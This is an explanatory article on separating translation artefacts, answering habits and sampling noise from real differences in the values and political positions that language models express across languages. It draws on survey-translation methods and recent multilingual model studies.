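# Telling translation problems from cultural variation in the values that language models express in different languages

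## Asking a model the same question in two languages

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question in many languages, but the opinions they express sometimes change with the language. Researchers usually study this with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. One such questionnaire includes the statement "Work is a duty towards society". A model might pick "agree" in English but "disagree" when the statement reads "Arbeit ist eine Pflicht gegenüber der Gesellschaft". Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, use this pair of answers to illustrate a model that behaves like a crowd of monolingual ones. The German answer is hypothetical. Of the seven models they studied most closely, none mostly disagreed with the statement in any of eight languages.

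Such a pair of answers could have several quite different causes, and we can't tell which from the two answers alone. *Pflicht* may sound sterner than "duty", which would make the German statement stronger than the English one. The model may favour the German words for "disagree", or whichever option comes last, whatever the statement is about. It might also have given two different answers if asked twice in English. Or it may actually express a different position on work when it writes German, and that position may or may not suit the reader.

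### What a questionnaire measures

Survey researchers can't observe a person's work ethic directly, so they treat it as a construct, an attitude or value that they infer from many answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models in eleven languages, treats the values of whole societies in the same way. Researchers measure a construct with items, each of which is one question or statement together with its answer options. Baumgartner and Weijters point out in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research* that translation problems arise in both the statement and the response scale. An instrument is a fixed set of items that researchers score together.

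The work item has five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which a researcher might score from 5 down to 1. Scores on several items then combine into a score for the construct. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested early language models with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-item survey of national cultures. The survey yields scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, each computed from four items by a fixed formula.

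Comparing a model's answers on several items is safer than relying on one. The European Values Study, the source of the duty statement, also includes "People who don't work turn lazy" and "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time". If the model's German and English answers differ only on the duty statement, the likely cause is something peculiar to that statement. One badly chosen word could not fully explain a difference on all three. Psychometricians formalize this reasoning with tests of measurement invariance, the property that people with the same level of a construct are expected to give the same answers whatever their group or language.

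### How researchers put a questionnaire to a model

Researchers have to decide what counts as a model's answer to a survey question, which a person would answer by ticking a box. The simplest method is a forced choice, in which they list the options in the prompt and instruct the model to reply with one of them and nothing else. Software can enforce this by blocking any other output.

It is also possible to skip the reply. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers label the options 1 to 5, stop at the point where the answer would begin, and read off the probabilities of the five labels. Since other tokens take up some of the probability, they rescale. If *l*ₖ is the logarithm of the probability of label *k*, the share of option *k* is

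*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / [exp(*l*₁) + exp(*l*₂) + … + exp(*l*₅)].

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used this rule where the probabilities were available and counted ten sampled answers instead where they were not. It also collected free-form responses, which GPT-4.1 sorted into five categories. Two people annotated a random hundred of these responses to check the sorting.

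The choice among these methods makes a large difference. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants on 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. In one test, they reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters, and checked whether a model still gave the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the larger models reached 0.74 with a forced choice and 0.76 with free text sorted afterwards, but only 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token. The researchers wanted models to imitate particular voters, so their accuracy ranking doesn't show which method best captures a model's own position, but the instability is a problem for either purpose.

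Even when the format is fixed, the way a model generates its answers can affect the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the mean squared distance between their answers and a country's average, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One Mistral model, reasoning before it answered, had a distance from Americans of 0.022 when Libovický sampled many answers and 0.188 when it always took the most probable next token. Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. Changing how the model chose tokens therefore changed its distance from Americans by more than the distance between any two countries in the comparison.

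Most of the literature still relies on short closed answers. Libovický's overview lists 25 earlier studies, 22 of which asked for a category or a number. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that forced choice systematically changes models' answers, but that the direction is disputed. Using the same method in both languages removes only part of the difficulty. For instance, the model that sorts free-text answers may be less accurate in German than in English, or German replies may more often begin with a phrase before naming an option.

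### Four sources of a difference

The possible explanations of the work example fit into a rough sum:

observed difference = difference in what the item asks + difference in answering habits + chance + difference in stance

The language effect is any observed difference between one model's answers to the same item in two languages, whatever its cause. In the work example, the effect is two points if "agree" is scored as 4 and "disagree" as 2.

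Translation can change what a question asks, and any resulting difference in answers is a translation artefact. Baumgartner and Weijters retell a case from a survey of people in which Danes seemed far more tolerant than other Europeans of immigrants involved in crime. Researchers then noticed that the Danish word for "crime" also covered mild offences such as traffic violations, so the Danes had answered a different question.

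An answering habit is a tendency to prefer a word, a position or a part of the scale regardless of content. Human respondents have such habits too. Some agree with almost anything, others avoid the ends of the scale, and these habits differ between cultures. Baumgartner and Weijters warn that groups with the same views can therefore get different scores.

A model's answers depend partly on chance because it usually draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes. Always taking the most probable option removes the randomness but can exaggerate small differences. A model that splits 51 to 49 between "agree" and "disagree" in English, and 49 to 51 in German, will seem to contradict itself. Seven of the 25 studies in Libovický's overview drew a single sample, which makes it impossible to tell how much the answers would have varied if the question had been repeated.

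What remains is stance, the position an answer expresses on the item's content, apart from its wording or coding. The word does not imply that a model believes anything.

The sum is a guide to looking for causes rather than an exact equation, because the terms affect one another. A translation that broadens a word changes the answer only if the model takes a different position on the broader question. A Dane who objected to traffic offenders as much as to burglars would have answered both versions alike. The effect of a habit of agreeing also depends on the model's stance. If the habit adds a point in German, it can raise a 3 to a 4, but it cannot raise a 5, which is already the top of the scale. No single experiment will therefore give a separate value for each of the four terms, though a good one can hold some of them constant while another varies.

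Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did comparable bookkeeping for differences between models. They put ten value questions to twelve models and computed, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The numerator adds the spread across repeated runs to the spread across rewordings of the instructions around the question, and the denominator is the spread of average answers across models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases (42%), which means the noise was larger than the difference a researcher would want to interpret. This figure does not apply to comparisons between languages, because the ratio compares noise with differences between models. Those differences may reflect the models' answering habits as well as the positions they express.

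Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about political questionnaires. A gap between groups can come partly from a real difference in the construct and partly from items that work differently in each group, and its size does not show how much each contributes.

### When a difference is a defect

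Localisation is a change in a model's answer that fits the user's norms or circumstances. Of the four terms, only a difference in stance can be localisation. A mistranslated word, a bias towards the last option or random sampling may move the answer closer to what German users think, but only by chance, and could move it the other way on another item or run.

A difference in stance between languages is not necessarily localisation either. In King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023), 74% of people in Germany agree that work is a duty towards society, against 60% in the United Kingdom. IHSN's *Work is a duty towards society (Q40)* (2023), the catalogue entry for the German data, gives the share who chose "disagree" as 12.4%. A model that agreed in English and disagreed in German would have moved away from the German majority, so even if the difference were real, it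 would be hard to defend as a service to Germans.

A defect is a failure to give users of some language the stance that the model ought to give them. The stance may change with the language without good reason, or stay the same when the user's situation calls for a change. The definition deliberately relies on a judgement about what the model ought to do, which depends on who is asking, what the language reveals about that person, and whether the value should be allowed to vary. A translation artefact is a fault in the questionnaire, so the two versions may be different questions and the model may have answered both well.

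Developers and researchers differ on how much a model's answers should vary with the language. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* allows localisation to affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". That rules out much variation, but it doesn't settle the work item, because whether work is a duty is not a matter of fact. *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no position on whether variation between languages is desirable. Such variation can bring a model closer to the people who speak a language, but it also makes the model less consistent. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) argues that a model should not change its stance on subjective cultural topics merely because the language has changed, provided that the persona (the description of the user in the prompt) stays the same. That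 condition matters because an ordinary chat often includes no such description, and the language may then be the model's best clue about the user.

### Identical answers can also hide a problem

Cross-language consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in every language. It does not measure the quality of the answers. A model can score 60% on a factual test in each of two languages but miss entirely different questions in each, so that it answers only 20% of the questions correctly in both. It can also give the same wrong answer in every language, which counts as perfect consistency.

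For values, the 2026 paper on cross-lingual inconsistencies gives the example of a user from Mexico who receives the answer typical of the United States whatever language the prompt is in. The answer doesn't reflect the information about the user in the prompt. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found an actual case when it compared answers to English prompts with answers in the local language. The most consistent model, a version of LLaMA 3.1 without chat training, scored 0.920 for consistency because it was insensitive to the prompt language, and it was among the weakest at matching the cultures in question.

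Equal scores can conceal a difference in stance. If a model's position on work is one point lower in German, but a tendency to agree more in German adds one point, the scores in the two languages will match. An audit that checked only for gaps between scores would pass this model, as it would pass the one that failed the Mexican user.

### From early models to worldwide use

Arora and colleagues published the first study to measure cultural values in multilingual language models. They tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which came before chatbots and could only fill in blanks, so they rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …". The score for that sentence was the log probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages and matched each language with one country, such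 as Romanian with Romania and Korean with South Korea.

On the World Values Survey items, the models' answers differed significantly between 42% to 51% of the pairs of countries, depending on the model. But the study found no statistically significant correlation between the models' scores and human survey results on any of Hofstede's six dimensions or in any of the eleven categories of World Values Survey questions. A test with 13 countries can easily miss a weak correlation, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge for the Hofstede scores. The models' results also did not match one another well, though two of the models were trained on the same source, Wikipedia.

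The experiment measured the left-hand side of the sum above. Machine translation may have altered some of the items. The scores may also reflect word frequency. The word for "important" can be more common, relative to its opposite, in one language than in another, and a model that fills in blanks will reflect that difference whatever the sentence is about. The result does show that when a model's answers change with the language, this alone is not evidence that they match the values of the people who speak it.

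In 2022 this mattered mostly to researchers. Since then, people around the world have started using chatbots in their own languages, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a growing number of studies in which a model's answers changed users' beliefs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that one company now serves many language groups through the same product, and that no group can see the answers the others receive.

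## How survey researchers make translated questions equivalent

The European Social Survey (ESS), which has surveyed people across Europe every two years since 2002, drafts its questionnaire in English, and national teams then translate it. The aim is to ask everyone the same question, but two questions can be the same in different ways. They may match word for word, have the same meaning without corresponding word for word, or measure the same construct. Researchers call the last of these functional equivalence, and they need it to compare answers. *A procedure to prevent differences in translated survey items using SQP* (Zavala-Rojas, 2014) takes the idea from Erwin Scheuch, who argued in 1968 that questions need not look identical as long as they work the same way in the analysis.

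### Words, meaning and function

In *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, Dorer (2022) gives the example of a question about how often people "meet socially" with friends, relatives or colleagues. A literal German translation could make people think of receptions and balls. Some national teams preserved the meaning by instead asking how often people meet "on a private basis" or outside working hours.

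An accurately translated question can still measure the wrong thing. To measure political activity, the European Social Survey (ESS) has asked, among other questions, whether people wore or displayed a campaign badge or sticker in the last twelve months. One national team pointed out that people in their country used other symbols, so even very active citizens might have answered no to an accurate translation of "badge". The ESS told the team to ask about flags or scarves if those were the usual symbols. A question about scarves could then measure the same kind of activity there as the question about badges does in Britain.

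Adaptation is a deliberate change to an item so that it measures the same construct in another culture. It is better than translation when the thing the item mentions is missing from a culture or plays a different part in it, so that no faithful wording would work. But adaptation can make answers harder to compare. Suppose a question about political activity asks about wearing scarves in one country and badges elsewhere. If more people report wearing scarves than badges, they may be more politically active, or they may own more scarves. The European Social Survey therefore forbids national teams to adapt an item without approval from its central staff, and asks them to reproduce even the weaknesses of the English text. Some teams once added christenings to a question about attending religious services "apart from special occasions such as weddings and funerals". Dorer tells translators not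 to do this, because an extra example changes the question.

Connotations cause subtler failures. In the European Values Study, Spanish scores on an item about loyalty did not fit the rest of the Spanish results. The Spanish word for loyalty turned out to suggest sexual faithfulness, unlike the words used in other languages. The translation would have looked correct in a dictionary, and researchers noticed the problem only because the scores were odd.

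### The team method

The ESS starts looking for such problems while the English questionnaire is still a draft. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes the first attempt, in which teams translated draft questions into Swiss French and Polish to find out what was hard to translate while the drafters could still change the English. Zavala-Rojas points out that a change that solves a problem in Polish may create one in a language that nobody has tried yet.

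Once the English text is final, the national teams follow a procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). At least two people translate into their mother tongue, and the ESS prefers each to translate the whole questionnaire independently. They work from an annotated source text, which defines "meet socially", for instance, as meeting by choice rather than for work or out of duty.

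The translators then meet with a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design, and compare their versions item by item. Dorer expects a thorough discussion to cover only four or five items an hour. The group has to discuss every new item, even those the translators agree on, since two people can independently choose the same poor wording. If the group can't settle a point, an adjudicator decides. The adjudicator must understand the research topic and the survey design and be proficient in both languages.

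Two outside groups then check the translation. The company cApStAn examines a sample of the new or changed items, though the national team can reject its suggestions, and researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona look for typical slips, such as a wrongly translated instruction. The team then pretests the questionnaire on a small number of people. It documents its decisions throughout. If a team replaces "race" with "skin colour" because the first word is unacceptable given the country's history, it records the reason so that later analysts know the change was deliberate.

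The procedure catches many but not all careless mistakes. One country's translators misread "wealthy" as "healthy", and teams from other countries with the same language copied the error when they compared versions.

Zavala-Rojas's more basic objection is that every decision in TRAPD rests on somebody's judgement. The team may agree that two items are equivalent, but nothing in the procedure tests whether they are, and a small pretest can't support statistical conclusions. The PISA study of 15-year-olds' skills did test this. It collected an average of more than 200 answers per item in most participating countries and dropped items that worked differently between countries. Most surveys can't afford such a test.

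Cognitive interviews are a cheaper way to learn how respondents understand a question. An interviewer asks a few people to think aloud while they answer, or to explain afterwards how they reached their answer. This can reveal misreadings that experts would miss because they already know the intended meaning. Such interviews are harder to compare across languages. Zavala-Rojas cites a study in four languages in which the groups differed in how they talked to the interviewer, not in how they understood the items.

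### Why back-translation misses errors

In back-translation, someone translates the translated questionnaire back into English, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The method is popular partly because it lets researchers check a translation in a language they can't read. But they are comparing two English texts, so they don't directly check the wording that respondents will see.

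A literal German translation of "meet socially" would probably be translated back into English as "meet socially" and pass. The Spanish loyalty item would probably pass too, because the connotation that caused the problem would be lost in the translation back into English. A faithful translation of a question about badges would probably also pass, even in a country where nobody wears them. But the better German wording might be translated back as "meet privately" and look like a mistake. Translators who know their work will be checked this way also have a reason to stay close to the English, even if the result reads badly.

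Back-translation is useful for finding slips, and it would have caught "healthy" for "wealthy". But a back-translation that matches the original is weak evidence that the two versions are equivalent. The same is true when researchers use back-translation to check items they have machine-translated for a language model.

### Why answer scales are hard to translate

Many ESS questions have a scale that runs from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Dorer explains that "extremely" has to mark the end of the scale. Translators can use a word that means "completely" or "absolutely", but not one that only means "very", because it leaves room for something stronger. In some languages, no single adverb goes naturally with both "good" and "bad". In one of Dorer's examples, a team had to pair "extremely bad" with "completely good". In another, the translators found it very difficult to distinguish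 "extremely" from "very".

"Agree strongly" raises the same difficulty. Suppose its usual translation in some language sounds closer to "agree totally". A person who agrees firmly, but with a few reservations, might choose "agree strongly" in English and plain "agree" in the other language. Their score on a five-point scale would then drop from 5 to 4, although their opinion is the same.

A mistranslated answer option can do more damage than a mistranslated statement, because many items share the same answer options. Comparing an item with the other items about work can expose a wrong word for "duty". The same comparison can miss a translation of "agree strongly" that is too strong, because answers to all the items worded in the same direction can shift together. The result then looks like a real difference in the construct.

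Sometimes a translator has to choose which features of a question to preserve. An ESS question asked "how slowly or quickly" the police would arrive at a violent crime nearby. According to Zavala-Rojas, natural Lithuanian can't combine the question word "how" with both "slowly" and "quickly". The Lithuanian team dropped "how" and kept both adverbs so that the question did not favour either end of the scale. Zavala-Rojas proposes coding about sixty formal features of each language version, such as the number of answer options and whether the question mentions both ends of the scale, and comparing the codes. This can reveal differences in form before the survey begins, but it would not have found the problem with the Spanish word for loyalty.

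### Testing a values scale across languages

Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, tried to measure how much less comparable answers become when a survey uses more than one language. They studied a 21-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which the European Social Survey (ESS) used to measure ten basic values, such as power, tradition and security. Each item described a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rated on a six-point scale how much this person was like them.

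The data came from rounds 2 and 3 of the ESS, between 2004 and 2007, with about 17,000 respondents in each round. The data covered ten countries or parts of countries whose people had answered in English, French, German or Dutch. Davidov and De Beuckelaer first had to merge some of the ten values, because the answers did not separate them clearly. They then tested for scalar equivalence, the form of measurement invariance that researchers need before they can compare two countries' average scores. They used a lenient version of the test, in which a value passes if at least two of its items work the same way in both places.

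All ten populations together failed even this version in both rounds. Davidov and De Beuckelaer then compared 30 randomly drawn pairs of populations that used different languages and 16 pairs that shared a language.

| Values that failed the test | Different languages (30 pairs) | Same language (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| Three or more | 20% | 0% |

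Pairs that shared a language did better, but half of them still failed on at least one value. The English-speaking and Dutch-speaking pairs always passed, so all eight failures must have come from the twelve French-speaking and German-speaking pairs. Those twelve had a failure rate of 67%, not far below the 73% for pairs with different languages. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the numbers are small and the same ten populations appear repeatedly.

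It is also unclear how much of the advantage is due to language. Two countries that share a language don't need an English concept translated into German for one and French for the other. But countries such as Germany and Austria also share other parts of their culture, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the rest of the culture. Doing so would require data on values from many culturally diverse countries with the same language, and they knew of none. Countries that share a language may also use different questionnaires, because the ESS encourages them to coordinate their translations but doesn't require identical wording.

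The ESS has since replaced the scale. In the Swiss version of the European Social Survey's *ESS 2025 Questionnaire (Round 12)* (2026), the new scale has 20 items, all reworded. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) explains the changes. The old items came in separate versions for men and women, and they often contained two statements, so a respondent could agree with one and not the other. The new items each make a single statement about "this person", for example "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations."

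The gender-neutral wording was itself hard to translate. English speakers can refer to "this person" as "they", but most of the other ESS languages have no equivalent. French *personne* is grammatically feminine, so the French version may have to continue with *elle*, "she". The ESS accepted this where translators could not find a better solution.

Cognitive interviews with 21 people in Germany, held in Arabic, German and Russian, revealed problems that had little to do with vocabulary. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or at the time of the interview, so the researchers added "now" to the introduction. Another item describes someone who values a strong state that can protect its people, and one participant did not know which state was meant. The translators' notes now specify the country where the respondent lives, but respondents never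 see these notes, so the clarification helps them only if translators build it into the wording.

This ambiguity could also affect a language model. Because the model doesn't live in any country, it might interpret "the state" as Germany when the item is in German and as the United States when it is in English. Its two answers would then be about different states, even though the translation was correct.

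### Errors in official translations

In the 2001 World Values Survey, 99% of respondents in Vietnam approved of military rule. In the next round, a few years later, about a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing for Good Authority, attributes the fall to a change in translation. The English item was "Having the army rule", but the 2001 Vietnamese questionnaire asked about "the role of the military". Similarly, an item about a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections was translated as "the role of a leader", and its approval later fell from 99% to 9%. Kurzman could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire, so his explanation is an inference, though a strong one. Approval stayed above 90% in both rounds for an item on democracy, which still asked about democracy in the 2001 translation.

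Similar cases occurred in Iran and Peru. Iran's questionnaire asked about "strong government" in 2000 and "military government" in 2007, and support fell from five sixths to a third. In Peru, the share of people who considered unselfishness an important quality for children to learn rose from 16% to 50% in five years, after the Spanish wording changed from terms for thinking of others and altruism to *solidaridad*.

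Before Kurzman's article, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had noticed the strange Vietnamese result and suggested that it arose because the army was a symbol of national liberation. This explanation is plausible, which shows how easily a translation problem can be mistaken for a cultural difference. Researchers who find that a model's answers are more favourable to the army in Vietnamese could make the same mistake.

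A departure from the English is not always an error. Kurzman also reports that the Polish and Russian versions of "Progress toward a society in which ideas count more than money" use the word for "ideals". He leaves open whether "ideals" conveys the intended contrast better than a literal translation would.

More recent questionnaires have translation problems too. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of GPT-4o and an earlier model with people's answers to the World Values Survey of 2018 to 2023. They asked native speakers to check the official questionnaires against the English. In Hausa, the word used for crime meant terrorism. The Swahili word *imani* did not fully convey "religion". The Chinese version left out "long-term care" in one question and "for a man" in another. One English statement is that children suffer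 "when a mother works for pay", but in the Vietnamese version they suffer when a mother spends too much time working. A person or a model could reject the English statement and accept the Vietnamese one without contradiction.

These notes are judgements and can be wrong. For example, the Russian checker objected that *domashnyaya khozyayka* means something like "an owner who is at home" rather than "housewife". That is roughly the literal meaning, but the phrase is an ordinary Russian term for a housewife.

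Kazemi and colleagues generally kept the official wording even where they had found a discrepancy, because they wanted to compare a model with the people in each country who had answered that wording. If the model and the Vietnamese respondents both read about mothers who work too much, their answers are comparable. But a researcher who compares the model's Vietnamese and English answers is comparing answers to two different questions. Official translations are therefore not always equivalent, and using them does not rule out translation artefacts.

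## Testing whether translation explains a model's changed answer

Suppose a model agrees in English that work is a duty towards society but disagrees in German. Reading the two statements side by side may reveal a bad translation, but some faults can't be found by reading, such as the one with the Spanish word for loyalty. Researchers therefore also run experiments in which they keep the model the same, change the translation, the wording or the whole questionnaire, and check whether the difference between the languages remains.

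### Four controls

The most direct control is a second translation by someone who has not seen the first. The second translator might write *Verpflichtung* instead of *Pflicht*. If the model now agrees in German too, its earlier disagreement depended on the first translator's wording. The second translator may be the one who made a mistake, so this doesn't show which version is better. If the model still disagrees, a slip by one translator can't be the cause. But if German has no word with exactly the force of "duty", both translations will change the meaning in the same way.

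Researchers can also reword the item within one language, for instance by asking in English whether people owe it to society to work. If that changes the model's answer as much as switching to German did, rewording alone could explain the difference, because every translation is also a rewording. Wording is a poor explanation if the answer stays the same across several English versions and across several German ones but differs between the two languages. A paraphrase can also change the meaning, so it needs as much checking as a translation.

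In an audit, bilingual readers compare each translated item with the original and flag changes of meaning. They should do this before anyone has looked at the model's answers, because people who know which item's answer changed most will look hardest for a fault there. The researchers then drop the flagged items and recalculate the difference between languages. If the difference disappears, the flagged items were responsible for it. If it remains, the cause lies in the other items or in something that affects them all, although the readers may have overlooked a connotation.

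Researchers can also test the model on a second questionnaire with different items. If a model moves to the left in Spanish on two unrelated political questionnaires, no single mistranslation can explain it. A shift on only one is evidence about that questionnaire's items, but little evidence about the model's politics in general. Even a shift on both could come from an answering habit, such as choosing "strongly" more readily in Spanish.

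### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used all four controls in one study. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large and Qwen-2.5 the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, an online test of 62 political statements. For each statement, the model chose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each model took the test four times in each language.

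The test gives a position on two axes that run from −10 to 10. The economic axis goes from left to right and uses 18 statements. The social axis goes from libertarian to authoritarian and uses 43, and one statement counts towards neither. Each possible answer has a fixed weight, and

economic position = (sum of weights) / 8 + 0.38.

The social axis uses 19.5 and 2.41 in place of 8 and 0.38. When researchers subtract the English position from the Spanish one, the constant drops out:

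shift = (1/8) × Σ (average weight in Spanish − average weight in English).

The sum covers the 18 economic statements and the averages cover the four runs, so readers can see how much each statement contributes.

To check whether a shift depended on just a handful of statements, the researchers recalculated each shift 10,000 times, using a new random draw of statements, with replacement, each time. We can call a shift robust if the middle 90% of these values lie on one side of zero. Of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), 13 were robust.

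All five models scored on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French scored on the authoritarian side. GPT-3.5 was 4.781 points further to the economic right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 was 1.719 points further to the left.

The order of the models changed too. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, four reversed order between English and Spanish on each axis. Between English and French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Shuffling the models at random would reverse five pairs on average, so the English ranking barely predicted the other two. The English ranking was already fragile, because the models' economic positions in English were only 0.575 points apart on average.

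### Which shifts survived

For the second translation, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL, a machine translation service, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version. Twelve of the thirteen shifts that were robust with the official translation stayed robust and kept their direction. Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish shrank from −1.719 to −1.188 and was no longer robust. This is good evidence that the official translators' choices did not create the overall pattern. However, the thirteen shifts are not independent, since any two of a model's three shifts on an axis determine the third. Some details also depended on the translation, as six more shifts became robust and Qwen-2.5's economic difference between Spanish and French changed from −0.312 to +1.062.

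The blind audit flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed in the official Spanish version. These ten make up 16% of the questionnaire. They accounted for 17% of the total Spanish–English movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, where the total is the sum of the sizes of all statements' contributions, regardless of direction. They therefore moved the results by little more than their share, and leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust Spanish–English shift. However, the five statements that contributed most accounted for 57% of the movement on the economic axis and 38% on the social axis, and some of these five differ in substance between the two languages.

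Paraphrasing disrupted the results more. The researchers paraphrased the statements by having DeepL translate each language version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements. The table gives the economic shift from English to Spanish under each version of the questionnaire. Positive numbers mean the model was further right economically in Spanish.

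| Model | Official versions | DeepL translation | Paraphrased versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | +2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.188 | −1.562 |

GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, and three models that had barely differed between the languages were now further left in Spanish than in English. Much of this probably came from changes in the models' English positions. Paraphrasing the English statements moved four of the models between 0.906 and 2.469 points to the right, which altered all their comparisons with English. GPT-3.5's difference between Spanish and French, which does not involve English, hardly changed (−2.656 before, −2.625 after).

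For comparison, the average size of the Spanish–English economic shift under the official wording was 0.8 points. A mechanical rewording in one language could therefore shift a model's answers more than changing the language typically did. The comparison is rough because the researchers collected answers to the paraphrased questions in separate sessions and do not attribute the change to wording alone.

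Some shifts on the Political Compass appeared in every version of the test that the researchers used. GPT-4o was more libertarian in French than in English by 2.410 points with the official version, 2.000 with the DeepL translation and 2.423 with the paraphrases. GPT-5.2 was further to the economic left in French by 1.719, 1.625 and 3.062 points, respectively. These shifts are much more likely to reflect a difference in stance than those in the table above, except perhaps the shift for Mistral Large.

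The second test was the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further to the economic left on it in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5 did not move to the right. Of the three that moved left, only Mistral Large had also done so on the official Political Compass. Models scored differently across languages on both tests, but a researcher could not have predicted from one test which models would move on the other, or in which direction.

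Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore do not claim to have isolated an effect of language. In an earlier working paper, *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) had compared the official English and Spanish versions and conceded that they could not separate the model's behaviour from the translation. The new controls rule out the official translations as the only cause. They still can't show how much of a shift is due to language and how much to wording, because the shift's size, and sometimes its direction, depends on the wording used to measure it.

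### Why studies disagree

Unlike some other researchers, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found very few differences between languages. They asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed or disagreed with 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed more than half of their tests of robustness to rewording. Overall, answers in the other four languages were not significantly further left or right than answers in English. The clearest exception was that answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection.

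By contrast, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found significant differences between languages in all seven models it tested. *Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) tested 15 models and compared the effect of changing the prompt's language with that of adding a nationality to an English prompt, using a phrase such as "As a French citizen". A model's positions lay on average 1.24 points from their centre when the nationality changed and 3.15 points when the language changed.

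| Study | Questionnaire | Languages | Translations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeber and colleagues | Voting advice statements | 5 | Original wordings and translations | Few |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political Compass | 14 | Official | Many |
| Helwe and colleagues | Political Compass | 33 | Google Translate | Many |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Political Compass and IDRlabs | 3 | Official and DeepL | Many, but varying with the wording |

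Researchers found many differences with both official and machine translations, so the source of the translations does not explain the disagreement. The source may still have inflated the figure of 3.15. The nationality prompts were all in English, so translation errors could increase the distance between languages but not between nationalities.

The choice of languages explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Gurgurov and colleagues list every pair of languages that differed significantly. The list includes 26 of the 140 comparisons (19%) among the five languages that Weeber's team used, and 397 of the 1,134 comparisons (35%) among the remaining pairs. Western European languages seem to produce more similar answers. But the choice of languages can't explain the studies' different results for Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested. Weeber and colleagues found no significant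 difference between the five languages on any issue, while five of the 20 comparisons between them in the other study were significant.

One likely reason is that the two teams measured significance against different kinds of variation. Weeber and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement over 72 wordings and compared the languages across statements. A model's answers vary widely from one statement to the next, so a small shift between languages is hard to detect. Gurgurov and colleagues turned the answers into one economic and one social score, and repeated this with eleven phrasings of the surrounding instructions. For each axis, they compared the eleven scores in one language with the eleven in another. If the scores within each language lie close together, even a small gap between languages is significant.

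The second method has a serious weakness as a test for translation problems because its eleven phrasings changed only the prompt around each statement. A mistranslated statement would affect all eleven scores and look like a stable political difference.

The questionnaires also differ in how easily a translator can change the emphasis of their statements. A typical voting advice statement is "Cannabis use should be legalized." A translator has many more chances to change the emphasis of the Political Compass item on whether economic globalisation, if inevitable, should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. Results can depend on the questionnaire even within one country. Barmettler (2026) found this in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, which compared a Swiss voting advice questionnaire with the official texts of Swiss referendums.

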